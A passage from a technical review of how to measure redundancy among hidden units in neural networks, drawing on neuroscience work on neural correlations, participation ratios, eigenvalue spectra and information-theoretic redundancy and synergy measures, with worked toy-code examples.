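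Adding more parity units increases the contrast. Three bits have seven possible parities: the three single bits, the three pairs and all three together. A layer with one unit for each has 21 pairs of units, all with a correlation of 0, but it carries only 3 bits. Its redundancy in Shannon's sense is 4/7, higher than that of the duplicate code (c), and it can lose any three units and still carry all 3 bits. With 10 bits, the same construction gives 1,023 units, no two of which correlate.

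The construction is artificial, so it is an open question how close trained networks come to such codes. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that averages and pairwise correlations are not enough to decide which class an image belongs to, so networks that classify images must pick up higher-order correlations in the data. This argument makes higher-order dependence between hidden units plausible, but it is not a measurement of that dependence. Even without such dependence, many weak pairwise correlations can have a substantial combined effect.

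### Signal and noise correlation

Two nerve cells can vary together because they respond to the same stimuli, or because something else affects them both. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways*, a review of research on fish that sense electric fields, describes how neuroscientists split the raw correlation into these two parts. Signal correlation compares the cells' average responses across different stimuli. Noise correlation compares their fluctuations around those averages when the same stimulus appears again and again. For covariances, the top of the correlation formula divided by the number of observations, the split is exact:

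total covariance = covariance of the average responses + average covariance with the stimulus held fixed

A trained network with fixed weights and no random components gives the same response to the same input every time. The noise term is therefore zero, and any correlation across examples is signal correlation. Two units correlate only because they respond similarly to the inputs in the test set.

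Many of the best-known findings about correlations in brains concern the noise term. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) explain in *Neural population coding* that if neurons have identical preferences, even weak positive noise correlations limit the benefit of averaging them, because the shared fluctuation remains in the average. But noise correlations do not always reduce information. According to Koren and Panzeri (2026) in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, the main factor is whether they have the same sign as the signal correlations. Suppose two neurons both fire more for stimulus A than for stimulus B. If their fluctuations rise and fall together, a high fluctuation on a B trial looks like a response to A. If their fluctuations go in opposite directions, the sum of the two stays steady and the stimuli are easier to tell apart.

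These results do not transfer directly to artificial networks. In brains, shared fluctuations come partly from changes in arousal and other internal states, which a fixed feed-forward network does not have. The timing of inputs also matters in brains. Koren and Panzeri describe recordings from mice in which noise correlations reduced the information in a population but were stronger when the animals chose correctly. They explain that neurons add up their inputs over very short periods, so inputs that arrive together drive them more effectively. A typical artificial unit has no such time limit and would not benefit from inputs arriving together. A low correlation across examples in an artificial layer therefore does not show that the layer avoids the averaging problem found in cortex.

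Researchers who want something like noise in an artificial network have several substitutes, and each measures something different:

- **Dropout left on during testing** makes the responses to one input vary. If it silences each unit in a layer independently, the noise it adds to that layer is uncorrelated by construction, and shared fluctuations arise only in later layers. Dropout during training also changes the code itself. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) found that it reduces correlations between hidden units, because units that always train together learn the same accidental features of the data.
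- **Small random changes to the input** spread through the network's own connections. If the changes to the input units are independent and equally large, the correlation between the totals of two first-layer units depends only on how similar their incoming weights are.
- **Variation within a class** treats all pictures of a 3, say, as repetitions of one stimulus. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* calls this kind of variation external noise, as opposed to the internal noise that remains when everything about the stimulus is fixed. Two units that both respond to slanted handwriting will correlate within the class. This is noise if the target is the digit and signal if the target is the slant.

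An experimenter can also add the noise directly. *Impact of internal noise on convolutional neural networks* (2025) injected both correlated and uncorrelated noise into trained image networks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise*, Dutta, Tripp and Taylor (2018) modelled the noise on the cortex by making its correlations depend on the distance between units and on what they respond to. A network with correlated noise performed best on partly hidden images in 10 of 12 cases. This is evidence that such noise can help training, but the designers chose the correlations, so the result doesn't show what networks develop by themselves.

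### Chance, rare firing and the choice of examples

Any finite set of examples produces some correlation by chance. To measure how much, researchers shuffle each unit's activations across examples, independently of the other units. Each unit keeps the same activations, but they now belong to the wrong examples, so any remaining correlation is due to chance. *Task-phase-specific dynamics of basal forebrain neuronal ensembles* used a version of this method for noise correlations in neural recordings, shuffling the order of trials for one neuron in each pair 100 times.

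Across N examples, correlations between unrelated units scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000. Their mean absolute value is about 0.8/√N, so it stays above 0 in practice. In the four-cluster task, with 200 training and 200 test examples, chance alone would give a mean absolute correlation of about 0.04. This is a more natural baseline than 0, and the 0.10 measured in configuration D is well above it.

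The number of pairs creates a second problem. If 1,000 units are unrelated, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of pairs will accept about 25,000. With 1,000 examples, the strongest of these accidental correlations would be about 0.15. One remedy is to record the strongest correlation in each shuffled matrix and accept only correlations in the original data that exceed nearly all of these maximums.

Rare firing limits how strong a correlation can be. *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex* points out that when a neuron either fires or does not, its correlations have hard bounds that widen as the firing rate rises. If two on-off units each fire on a fraction p of the examples, where p is at most one half, their correlation cannot fall below −p/(1 − p). At 3%, the average rate that Li and colleagues found in T5-Base, two units that never fire together would have a correlation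 of −0.03, which is close to the zero expected of unrelated units. Unequal rates also limit positive correlations. If one unit fires on half of the examples and another on 1%, and the second never fires without the first, their correlation is still only 0.10. A sparse layer can therefore have weak correlations just because its units rarely fire.

Correlation can also overstate how closely two units are related when they rarely fire. If each unit fires on only one example, and it happens to be the same example, their correlation is 1. Requiring a minimum number of firings per unit avoids this.

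Correlation is undefined for a unit that never changes, whether it is always silent or always on at the same level, because the formula divides zero by zero. In the constant layer, no correlations are defined. Researchers usually drop such units, but they should report how many they dropped. In the fastest configuration on the three-sign task, where most units were dead, the mean absolute correlation of 0.13 covers only about 170 of the 1,000 units.

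Changing the class balance of a test set can change the correlation between two units even if the network stays the same. Suppose two units each fire on 90% of cat pictures and 10% of dog pictures, independently within each class. In a test set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, they correlate at 0.64. If only 5% of the pictures show cats, the correlation falls to 0.25. Within either class it is 0. Shuffling each unit's responses separately among examples of the same class preserves the correlation that comes from the classes and destroys the rest. Neuroscientists use the same method to remove noise correlations, shuffling trials with the same stimulus.

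A further check is to repeat the measurement on a different set of inputs. *Synergistic population coding of natural communication stimuli by hindbrain electrosensory neurons* found that signal correlations between neurons in electric fish varied with the stimuli but noise correlations did not. Since an artificial network without randomness has only signal correlations, its entire correlation matrix may change with the inputs. As an extreme example, B1 and B2 in the bit code (b) have a correlation of 0 over all eight inputs, but 1 if the test set contains only 000, 001, 110 and 111. Splitting one test set into two random halves would not expose this, because both halves would lack the same inputs.

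### Correlations that depend on the output

Hidden units can develop correlations even when the inputs and labels are random. *Correlation of internal representations in feed-forward neural networks* (Engel, 1996) calculates these correlations for a simple type of network with K hidden units. Each unit is either on or off and has a separate set of inputs, and a fixed rule combines the units' states into a yes-or-no output. Training adjusts only the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, until the network has memorized as many random labels as it can.

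Before training, every on-off pattern of the hidden units is equally likely. Engel found that the effect of training follows a simple principle. Patterns that already produce the right output stay as they are, and each wrong pattern changes to one of the nearest patterns that produce the right output. The final correlations therefore depend on the rule that combines the units. With three hidden units and both labels equally common, the results are:

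| The output is "yes" when | Correlation of each pair |
|---|---|
| an even number of units are off (parity) | 0 |
| most units are on (majority) | −0.17 |
| all units are on (AND) | 0.26 |

The AND value comes from centring Engel's formula, which gives averages of uncentred products.

Under the majority rule, training corrects a wrong vote by changing as few units as necessary. As a result, seven out of eight "yes" examples end up with exactly two units on and one off, and the units tend to disagree. In larger networks, each pair's correlation is weaker, at −1/(2K) for K units, or −0.02 for 25 units. The AND rule has the opposite effect, because every "yes" requires all the units to be on.

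The majority network also shows how labels can mask a relationship between units. Within the "yes" examples alone, each pair of units correlates at −0.41. Across both labels, the correlation is only −0.17, because all the units tend to be on for "yes" and off for "no", which offsets much of the negative correlation.

Under the parity rule, correlations are zero for pairs of units and for every larger group except the full set. On its "yes" examples, a parity network with four hidden units produces exactly the eight patterns of the parity code (d), all equally often. So the parity code also arises through training when the output depends on all the units jointly.

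The calculation assumes replica symmetry, a simplification from statistical physics about how the possible solutions are arranged. Because this assumption gives the wrong storage capacity for such networks, *Correlations between hidden units in multilayer neural networks and replica symmetry breaking* (Malzahn and Engel, 1999) repeats the calculation for three hidden units with a less restrictive assumption. The correlation in the majority network weakened from −0.17 to −0.14, and the correlations in the other two networks did not change.

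Ordinary networks differ from this model because their hidden units share inputs, which can also create correlations, their output weights change during training, and their labels are not random. The values in the table therefore do not predict the correlations in a real layer. However, correlations in a real layer still depend on the output. Two layers can have different correlations because the next layer combines their units differently, and units can have a pairwise correlation of zero even when the output can only use them together.

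## Can many weak correlations add up to strong redundancy?

A correlation of 0.1 between two units is small, but a layer of 1,000 units has almost half a million pairs, so the combined effect can be large. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they tried to use recordings of two neurons at a time to estimate how much information a large group could carry.

### From pairs of neurons to a pool

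Gawne and Richmond (1993), in *How Independent Are the Messages Carried by Adjacent Inferior Temporal Cortical-Neurons*, recorded 28 pairs of neighbouring neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. On average, one neuron's mean responses to the stimuli explained 18.7% of the variance in the other's, a correlation of about 0.43. One neuron's fluctuations around those means explained only 5.5% of the variance in the other's fluctuations. The two neurons in a pair shared about 20% of their information about the stimulus, with no evidence of synergy.

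Gawne and Richmond argued that even this modest overlap severely limits a pool of neurons. Suppose each neuron carries an amount of information I₁, any two share a fraction y of it, and the overlaps are random. The second neuron then adds (1 − y)I₁. The third adds (1 − y)²I₁, because a piece of its information is new only if both earlier neurons lack it. For N neurons the total is

I(N) = I₁ × [1 + (1 − y) + … + (1 − y)^(N−1)] = I₁ × [1 − (1 − y)^N] / y

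With y = 0.2, two neurons carry 1.8 times as much information as one, ten carry about 4.5 times as much, and no number of neurons can carry more than 5 times as much. The tenth neuron adds only 13% of what it carries alone.

The limit depends on the overlaps being random, and pairwise measurements can't show whether they are. If all the neurons share the same 20% of their information and the other 80% is unique to each, every pair still overlaps by 20%, but ten neurons carry 8.2 times as much as one, and the total keeps growing as neurons are added. The formula can also overestimate the total. In the parity code (d), each unit carries 1 bit about which of the eight inputs is present, and no two units share any of it. With y = 0, the formula gives 4 bits for the four units, but they carry only 3.

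### The number of stimuli sets a ceiling

Rolls, Treves and Tovee (1997), in *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about neurons in the same lobe of the brain. They recorded 14 face-selective neurons while a macaque looked at 20 faces, ten times each. A decoding program estimated each neuron's typical responses from nine of the ten trials, then used the remaining trial to guess the face. It was right 14% of the time with one neuron and 67% of the time with all 14, compared with 5% by chance. The information it obtained rose from 0.33 bits with one neuron to 2.77 bits with all 14.

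Information grew almost in proportion to the number of neurons at first, then more slowly because the task limited the total. Identifying one of 20 faces takes log₂20 = 4.32 bits, but 14 neurons with 0.33 bits each would supply 4.62 bits if none of their information overlapped. Some overlap was therefore unavoidable, however different the neurons were. When Rolls and colleagues used only nine faces or four, the maximum dropped to 3.17 or 2 bits, and information leveled off with fewer neurons.

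The random-overlap formula fits these curves reasonably well, but y has a different meaning here. If the curve ends at the ceiling, I₁/y must equal the total information in the set of stimuli, so y is the share of that total that one neuron carries. For 20 faces, one neuron carries 0.33 of the 4.32 bits, or 7.6%, and the formula predicts 2.89 bits for 14 neurons, close to the measured 2.77. When Rolls and colleagues counted impulses over 50 milliseconds instead of 500, one neuron carried 0.13 bits. For 14 neurons, the formula then predicts 1.50 bits, and the measured value was 1.49.

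For the same neurons, the fitted curves gave an overlap of about 8% with 20 faces, 9% with nine and 19% with four. Rolls and colleagues argue that Gawne and Richmond overlooked this dependence on the number of stimuli. If the information in one neuron stays roughly constant as the number of stimuli grows, the overlap shrinks towards zero and the fivefold limit disappears.

Samengo and Treves (2002), in *Representational capacity of a set of independent neurons*, show that information about p stimuli levels off at log₂p bits as units are added, even if the units respond independently, so the ceiling alone can flatten the curve. They also show that information in a local code grows almost in proportion to the number of units as long as there are far fewer units than stimuli, so steady growth is not a sign of a distributed code. The growth is slower in a local code, however, because each unit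 carries less information. For 1,000 stimuli, an on-off unit that responds to only one of them carries about 0.011 bits, while a unit that responds to half of them carries 1 bit.

The optimistic conclusion rests on 14 neurons, which Rolls and colleagues recorded one at a time, so their data contain no shared fluctuations. *Invariant visual object recognition*, a later paper on the same brain area, describes the information as independent for at least tens of neurons, which leaves open what happens in much larger populations. In artificial networks the ceiling can be a bigger problem, because a layer may have thousands of units and the target only a few classes. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 3.32 bits. If each of 1,000 units carries 0.1 bits about the digit, the separate amounts add up to 100 bits, so much of the units' information must overlap even if no two units respond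 alike.

### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio avoids the ceiling because it needs no target. It estimates how many dimensions a layer's activity occupies. Each row of the activation matrix is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the points from many examples form a cloud. The calculation finds the direction in which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N of the covariance matrix, or of the correlation matrix if every unit has first been rescaled to a variance of 1. The participation ratio is

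PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) write in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the ratio is popular because it is stable. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, but would raise a count of nonzero eigenvalues by one.

The ratio depends directly on pairwise correlations, as Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, show for neurons in rats. For N units with a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to N. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the correlation matrix. These are N ones on the diagonal and N(N − 1) squared correlations, whose mean is m. The ratio is therefore

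PR = N² / [N + N(N − 1)m] = N / [1 + (N − 1)m]

For 1,000 units and m = 0.01, which is the value if every correlation is 0.1, the result is 1,000/10.99, or about 91 dimensions. Here are the results for other sizes:

| Typical correlation (root mean square) | m | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99 | 909 | 5,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 909 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
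| 0.32 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/m, so once a layer is large, adding more units with the same typical correlation adds almost no dimensions. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the dimensions of a 100-unit layer by half and those of a 10,000-unit layer by 99%. Anyone who claims that weak correlations mean weak redundancy should therefore at least report the number of units.

In large layers, even correlations that are hard to detect can lower the dimensionality. Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Weakly-correlated synapses promote dimension reduction in deep neural networks*, analysed deep networks with random weights and found that correlations of the order of 1/√N between units are enough, where N is the number of units in the layer. For 1,000 units, a correlation of about 0.03 halves the dimensionality. In their simulations, dimensionality fell from layer to layer, and it fell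 faster when different units had slightly correlated incoming weights. Random weights are a poor guide to what a particular task produces, but Zhou and Huang report the same main features in networks trained with a simple learning rule.

Lower dimensionality and greater redundancy are different things. The participation ratio is 7 for the local code (a) and 3 for both the bit code (b) and the duplicate code (c). The value for the duplicate code correctly reflects its copies. But the parity code (d) has a ratio of 4, the maximum for that code, because the ratio summarizes pairwise correlations, which do not capture the parity code's redundancy.

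Without rescaling, the participation ratio can also be low when the units are uncorrelated. If 999 units have a variance of 1, one has a variance of 1,000, and none are correlated, the ratio is about 4. Language models with a few huge activations could produce this result, so it matters whether a study used the covariance matrix or the correlation matrix.

### Too few examples and too much noise

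If a researcher records 1,000 independent units on 1,000 examples, chance correlations have a mean square of about 1/1,000, and the formula gives about 500 dimensions instead of 1,000. On 100 examples it gives about 91, the same as for a layer with real correlations of 0.1 and unlimited examples.

Chun and colleagues derive a general rule for this bias. If P is the number of examples and Q the number of recorded units, sampled from a much larger population, then approximately

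1/measured ratio = 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true ratio

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial layer, so the 1/Q term drops out when the question is about that layer alone. The bias is worst for layers with many dimensions. With 1,000 examples, a true value of 91 is estimated as 83, while a true value of 1,000 is estimated as 500. Using too few examples therefore makes layers look more alike than they are.

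The bias arises because the usual calculation includes products in which the same example appears more than once. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over products of different examples and, where necessary, different units. On artificial data with 50 true dimensions, their estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. By the rule above, the uncorrected ratio would be near 29 with 100 units and 200 inputs.

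They also tested the last layer of a Llama 3 language model, which has 4,096 units, on up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The uncorrected ratio depended heavily on the number of sentences, and the corrected ratio depended on it much less. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Comparisons between layers measured on the same examples are therefore more reliable than the values themselves, though the correction revealed finer differences that the uncorrected ratio did not show.

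Noise pushes the ratio in the opposite direction because it adds variance in every dimension. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes this problem in transformers, where the activity for a word varies with the context. Averaging over a limited number of contexts leaves some of that variation in the data, which raises the participation ratio towards the total number of dimensions. The size of the variation differed by a factor of 700 between the study's training runs, and better models had more of it. When models are compared, context effects could therefore look like extra dimensions. Splitting the contexts into two halves and using only the covariance between them corrects for this, because the leftover variation in one half is unrelated to that in the other.

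### Different layers with the same participation ratio

Even when the ratio is measured perfectly, layers with the same ratio can have different kinds of redundancy. For example, three hypothetical layers each have 1,000 units with a variance of 1 and a mean squared correlation of 0.01. In the first, one fluctuation affects all the units equally. In the second, the units form ten groups of 100 and are correlated only within their group. In the third, each unit is a random weighted mixture of the same 100 independent signals.

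| | One shared fluctuation | Ten groups | Mixtures of 100 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | 0.1 for every pair | 0.318 within groups, 0 between them | scattered around 0, typically 0.1 in size |
| Participation ratio | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 101 | 32 | about 17 |
| Directions with any variance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of a unit's variance that the others predict | 10% | 31% | 100% |
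| Variance of the average over all units | 0.10 | 0.03 | about 0.001 |

In the mixture layer, a weighted sum of 100 other units reproduces any given unit exactly, so hundreds of units are replaceable if later layers can adjust their weights. In the layer with the shared fluctuation, the other 999 units together predict only a tenth of any one unit's variance, and the rest is specific to that unit. Yet averaging helps least in this layer, because the average of all 1,000 units still has a tenth of the variance of a single unit. Whether this remaining variance is harmful depends on whether the fluctuation is noise or part of the signal.

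The three layers would be easy to tell apart using the full list of eigenvalues or a histogram of signed correlations, but a mean square or a participation ratio cannot distinguish them.

Mazzucato and colleagues give a formula for a layer divided into Q equal groups. If units correlate at ρ within each group and not at all between groups, the participation ratio can rise to Q/ρ², which is Q times the limit when every pair in the layer correlates at ρ. Subgroups can therefore keep the number of dimensions high for a given strength of correlation between similar units. The researchers used the formula to explain recordings from the taste area of the rat cortex, where dimensionality grew with the number of neurons, and faster between tastes than during them. A model network with clusters of connected neurons reproduced this difference.

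### Weak correlations in a strongly structured population

The participation ratio measures how widely activity spreads, but not how often particular patterns occur. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues studied these patterns in 40 cells of a salamander's retina during a film of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and noted which cells fired in each. Ninety per cent of the correlations between pairs of cells lay between −0.02 and 0.1, so weak that most people would probably treat the cells as independent.

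If the 40 cells had been independent, ten of them would have fired in the same window about once every three weeks. Ten did so several times a minute, about 100,000 times as often. Seven cells fired together about a thousand times as often as expected.

Such events could come from special groups of cells or from the combined effect of many weak pairwise correlations. Schneidman and colleagues built a model for groups of ten cells that matched the measured firing rates and pairwise correlations but was otherwise as random as possible. The model needs only 55 parameters to assign probabilities to all 1,024 possible patterns. In these small groups, the weak pairwise correlations accounted for about 90% of the total dependence among cells, measured as the reduction in entropy (the variety of patterns, in bits) compared with independent cells.

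Larger groups are harder to judge. In these recordings, dependence grew with the square of the number of cells, as the number of pairs does, while the entropy of independent cells grows only in proportion to their number. If both trends continued, dependence would equal that entropy at about 200 cells, and the population could produce only a single pattern. Real cells keep varying, so the trends cannot both continue, but Schneidman and colleagues took the growth in dependence as a sign of strong order. They also found three "check cells" that were more likely to fire when more of the other cells were active, in an almost linear relationship. Like D4 in the parity code (d), such cells could help to correct errors.

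Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, study a simple model in which each neuron fires when its input is above a threshold and all neurons receive part of their input from the same source. For neurons that fire 10% of the time and correlate at 0.1, pairwise correlations account for 98.7% of the dependence in groups of five but only 57% in very large populations. A pairwise model that works for a few units may therefore fail for a whole layer. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) also found strong higher-order correlations from common input in more realistic model neurons.

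In the same model, strong structure seems compatible with moderate redundancy in Shannon's sense. At a correlation of 0.05, the entropy of a large population levels off at 0.35 bits per neuron, compared with 0.47 bits for independent neurons that fire equally often. The loss is about a quarter, and total entropy still grows by 0.35 bits with each added neuron. The participation ratio makes the redundancy look much greater. For 10,000 such neurons, it is only about 385, or 4% of the maximum. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only the participation ratio could easily overstate how much the neurons repeat one another.

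Berry and Tkačik (2020), in *Clustering of Neural Activity*, argue that correlations like those in the retina organize activity into clusters that each act as one codeword. In each cluster, a certain number of cells from a small active set must fire while the rest of the population stays silent. They fitted a model with such clusters to recordings of up to about 200 retinal cells. Across repeats of the same natural film, the responses of individual cells varied, but the same clusters reappeared at the same moments. The clusters were less reliable with a flickering checkerboard.

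On this view, redundancy protects the message from noise and makes it easier to learn, because later neurons can discover the clusters without labels. Berry and Tkačik cite an estimate that the retina's output is about 11 times redundant, much more than they think is needed to suppress noise. In their pairwise model, the correlations were roughly three times stronger than necessary to put the population in a state that favours clusters.

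They expect the same in other brain areas because the pairwise model depends only on firing rates and correlations. That is plausible, but the model needs extra terms for more than about 40 retinal cells of mixed types, and it is unclear how similar another population's statistics would have to be. In a trained classifier, clusters also have a simpler explanation. If the examples fall into ten classes and the layer separates them well, its activity will form ten clusters whether or not those clusters correct any errors.

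### Reading redundancy from the eigenvalue spectrum

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, try to infer redundancy in artificial networks from the full list of eigenvalues. They rank the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fit a power law, in which the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^α. If α is close to zero, the spectrum is flat, activity uses all directions about equally and they call the code non-redundant. If α is strongly negative, most of the variance lies in a few directions and they call it redundant. They estimate the remaining capacity of a layer with n units as

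C(α) ≈ C − |α| n log(n/e)

where C is the capacity of the best dense code and e is about 2.718. The subtracted term comes from adding up the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

Weak correlations can produce a spectrum close to one with α = −1. Over 1,000 components, such a spectrum has a participation ratio of about 34. The ratio would be the same for 1,000 units with a variance of 1 and a typical correlation of 0.17.

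The proposed link between steep spectra and redundancy is error correction. If dropout silences a fraction D of the units in each of L layers, a code without spare capacity keeps only (1 − D)^L of its information, while a suitable redundant code can keep 1 − D through all the layers. With 20% dropout and ten layers, the first code keeps about 11% and the second can keep 80%. In a network trained to reproduce its input images, higher dropout generally made the spectrum steeper, as this account predicts.

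This seems to conflict with *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, which reports a theoretical finding that dropout reduces correlations between hidden units. The networks were different, so both results may hold. A covariance spectrum can also become steeper without any increase in correlation, because some units vary much more than others. The exponent α does not distinguish between these two causes.

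Without dropout, the image network's spectrum was fairly steep in the early layers, flatter in the middle and steepest at the end. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that the middle layers are less redundant. The early layers are weaker evidence about the learned code because natural images have a spectrum with an exponent close to −1, which a layer can pass on. In GPT-2 XL, a language model, α stayed above −1 throughout, which suggests a less redundant code by this measure.

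The exponents come from a line fitted only to components 10 to 50. This leaves out the largest eigenvalues, where a single shared fluctuation would appear, and the long tail of small ones. In the later layers of the image network, the spectrum departed clearly from a power law, so one exponent describes it poorly. The method also takes the variance along a direction as a measure of how much the network uses it, although a later layer can amplify and use a direction with little variance.

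A more basic assumption is that redundancy is linear, so that some units are weighted sums of others. Marshall and Kirchner suspect that the codes their networks learned were not entirely linear, and their criterion can miss nonlinear redundancy. For example, the layer with one unit for each of the seven parities of three bits has equal eigenvalues, so it has no redundancy by their criterion, but it can lose any three of its units without losing information.

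## How much task information do the units share?

Mutual information can detect nonlinear redundancy. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever form the relationship takes. For a hidden layer, the first variable is the activity of one or more units, and the second is the target.

### Mutual information and the redundancy-synergy index

The mutual information between the units X and the target Y is

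I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target, in bits, before observing the units, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the target is which of the eight inputs a toy code represents, H(Y) is 3 bits. Unit B1 in the bit code (b) always narrows the eight candidates to four, so it carries 1 bit. Unit A1 in the local code (a) removes all 3 bits when it is active, but it is active for only one of the eight inputs. When it is silent, seven candidates remain and the uncertainty falls by just 0.19 bits. On average, A1 carries 0.54 bits.

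The redundancy-synergy index adds up what each unit provides alone and subtracts what all of them provide together:

index = I(X₁; Y) + … + I(Xₙ; Y) − I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y)

A positive index means that the units repeat information about the target, and a negative one means that they provide more information together than the sum of what each provides separately. Among the toy codes, the index is 1.35 bits for the local code (a), 0 for the bit code (b), 3 for the duplicate code (c) and 1 for the parity code (d). It is 4 bits for the layer of seven uncorrelated parity units.

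Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, in *Group Redundancy Measures Reveal Redundancy Reduction in the Auditory Pathway*, define the index with the opposite sign and show that it has two terms. With the sign used here, it is the total dependence among the units minus their dependence when the target is held fixed. If the target is the input itself and the network has no randomness, fixing the target fixes every unit, so the second term is zero and the index cannot be negative. In such a network, synergy can outweigh redundancy only when the target is coarser than the input, such as a class label, because the units can still vary together within a class. For example, if the target is whether the label has an odd number of 1s, the bit code's index is −1.

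### Redundancy in the auditory pathway

Chechik and colleagues used the index to test Barlow's hypothesis that sensory pathways reduce redundancy. They played natural and modified birdsong to anaesthetised cats and recorded 16 cells in the inferior colliculus, which is in the midbrain, and 19 in the primary auditory cortex, two stages later in the pathway. In one analysis, they measured how much information the cells carried about the preceding 50 milliseconds of sound, sorted into 32 types. Single cortical cells carried about a tenth as much as midbrain cells did. However, the information in cortical cells added up almost as if the cells were independent, while groups of midbrain cells carried much less than the sum of what their cells carried individually.

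This difference became significant only in groups of more than ten cells, so it would not have shown up in a study of pairs. When the target was instead which recording was playing and the response was the number of impulses, the midbrain cells were more redundant even in pairs.

Chechik and colleagues recorded the cells at different times and assumed that they respond independently to any given sound. Under this assumption, the index can detect redundancy but not net synergy. A later study, *Reduction of Information Redundancy in the Ascending Auditory Pathway* (Chechik, Anderson and colleagues, 2006), added the thalamus, which lies between the midbrain and cortex. Midbrain neurons were again substantially more redundant than those in the thalamus or cortex, largely because of their preferences for particular frequencies.

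These results support Barlow's original hypothesis for small groups of neurons. They don't contradict his later argument that redundancy must rise along the pathway, because that argument concerns whole populations.

### Splitting the information of two units

An index of zero can mean that there is no redundancy and no synergy, or that there are equal amounts of both. Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate them. For two units, it divides the information into a redundant part R that either unit can supply, a part unique to each unit (U₁ and U₂), and a synergistic part S that requires both:

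I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The three quantities on the left can be calculated from data, but the right side has four unknowns. The equations determine the difference R − S, which is the redundancy-synergy index for two units, but not R or S individually. To calculate those, researchers have to define redundancy separately, and they disagree about how.

Suppose the target is the first two bits of the label, so that units B1 and B2 each provide 1 bit and together provide 2. At least two answers satisfy the equations. The one that seems natural is that each unit has 1 bit of unique information. Williams and Beer's own definition gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information, even though the two units are independent. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) report in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*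 that there are at least 19 approaches and no consensus, and that some of the properties researchers want from a definition are incompatible.

The number of parts grows rapidly with the number of units. With three units, for example, one part is the information available from unit 3 alone and also from units 1 and 2 together, but not from unit 1 or unit 2 alone. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) note in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* that there are 7,579 parts for five units and over 7.8 million for six. A complete decomposition is therefore infeasible even for a ten-unit layer.

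### How many units can supply information, and how many are essential

*Shannon observables* avoids both problems by calculating two averages that are the same under every definition of redundancy. The average degree of redundancy, r, is the number of units that can each supply a typical piece of information on their own. The average degree of vulnerability, v, is the number of units that are each necessary to obtain a typical piece of information.

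r = [sum of the information in each unit alone] / [information in all units]

v = [sum of the information lost when each unit is removed in turn] / [information in all units]

The number of quantities to calculate grows only linearly with the number of units. The redundancy-synergy index is r − 1 multiplied by the total information, so r is the same comparison on a different scale. The quantity v adds a measure of the information lost when a unit is removed.

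With the identity of the input as the target, all four toy codes carry 3 bits in total:

| Code | Sum of single units, bits | Lost with any one unit, bits | r | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Local | 4.35 | 0 | 1.45 | 0 |
| (b) Bit | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) Duplicate | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (d) Parity | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |

All pairwise correlations are zero in both the bit code (b) and the parity code (d), but losing one unit removes a third of the information in the bit code and none in the parity code. Weak correlations therefore do not show whether a layer can tolerate damage.

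A low value of one average does not imply a high value of the other. If any two of three units together provide some information but no single unit does, the redundancy and vulnerability of that information are both 0. The two averages can also rise together, as they do over a range of noise levels in an error-correcting code that *Shannon observables* analyses. In recordings of 54 resting adults, brain regions that received more redundant information from other regions also received less vulnerable information (a correlation of −0.73 across 62 regions), but the mathematics does not require this relationship.

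Averaging over a layer can also hide a mixture of different codes. Suppose a target has two bits. Two units together provide the first bit, which neither provides alone, and two other units each copy the second. For the whole layer, r and v are both 1, the same as for the bit code (b), even though no unit carries unique information. Calculating the averages separately for each pair would reveal the difference, but the researcher would already have to suspect which units belong together.

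Vulnerability measures the information available to an ideal reader. The local code (a) has a vulnerability of 0 because, if A1 fails, for example, such a reader can still identify the input as 000 from the silence of the other seven units. Földiák's rating of local codes as having no tolerance of faults describes a network that reads each item from its own unit. In that network, a later unit that fires only when A1 does will stop working if A1 fails.

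### A digit classifier with five-unit layers

*Shannon observables* applied both averages to networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Each network had five hidden layers, and the analysis covered three consecutive ones with five units each. During training and testing, every activation was rounded to one of eight levels, chosen at random from the two nearest. Ten networks with different starting weights averaged 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 95.5% on new ones.

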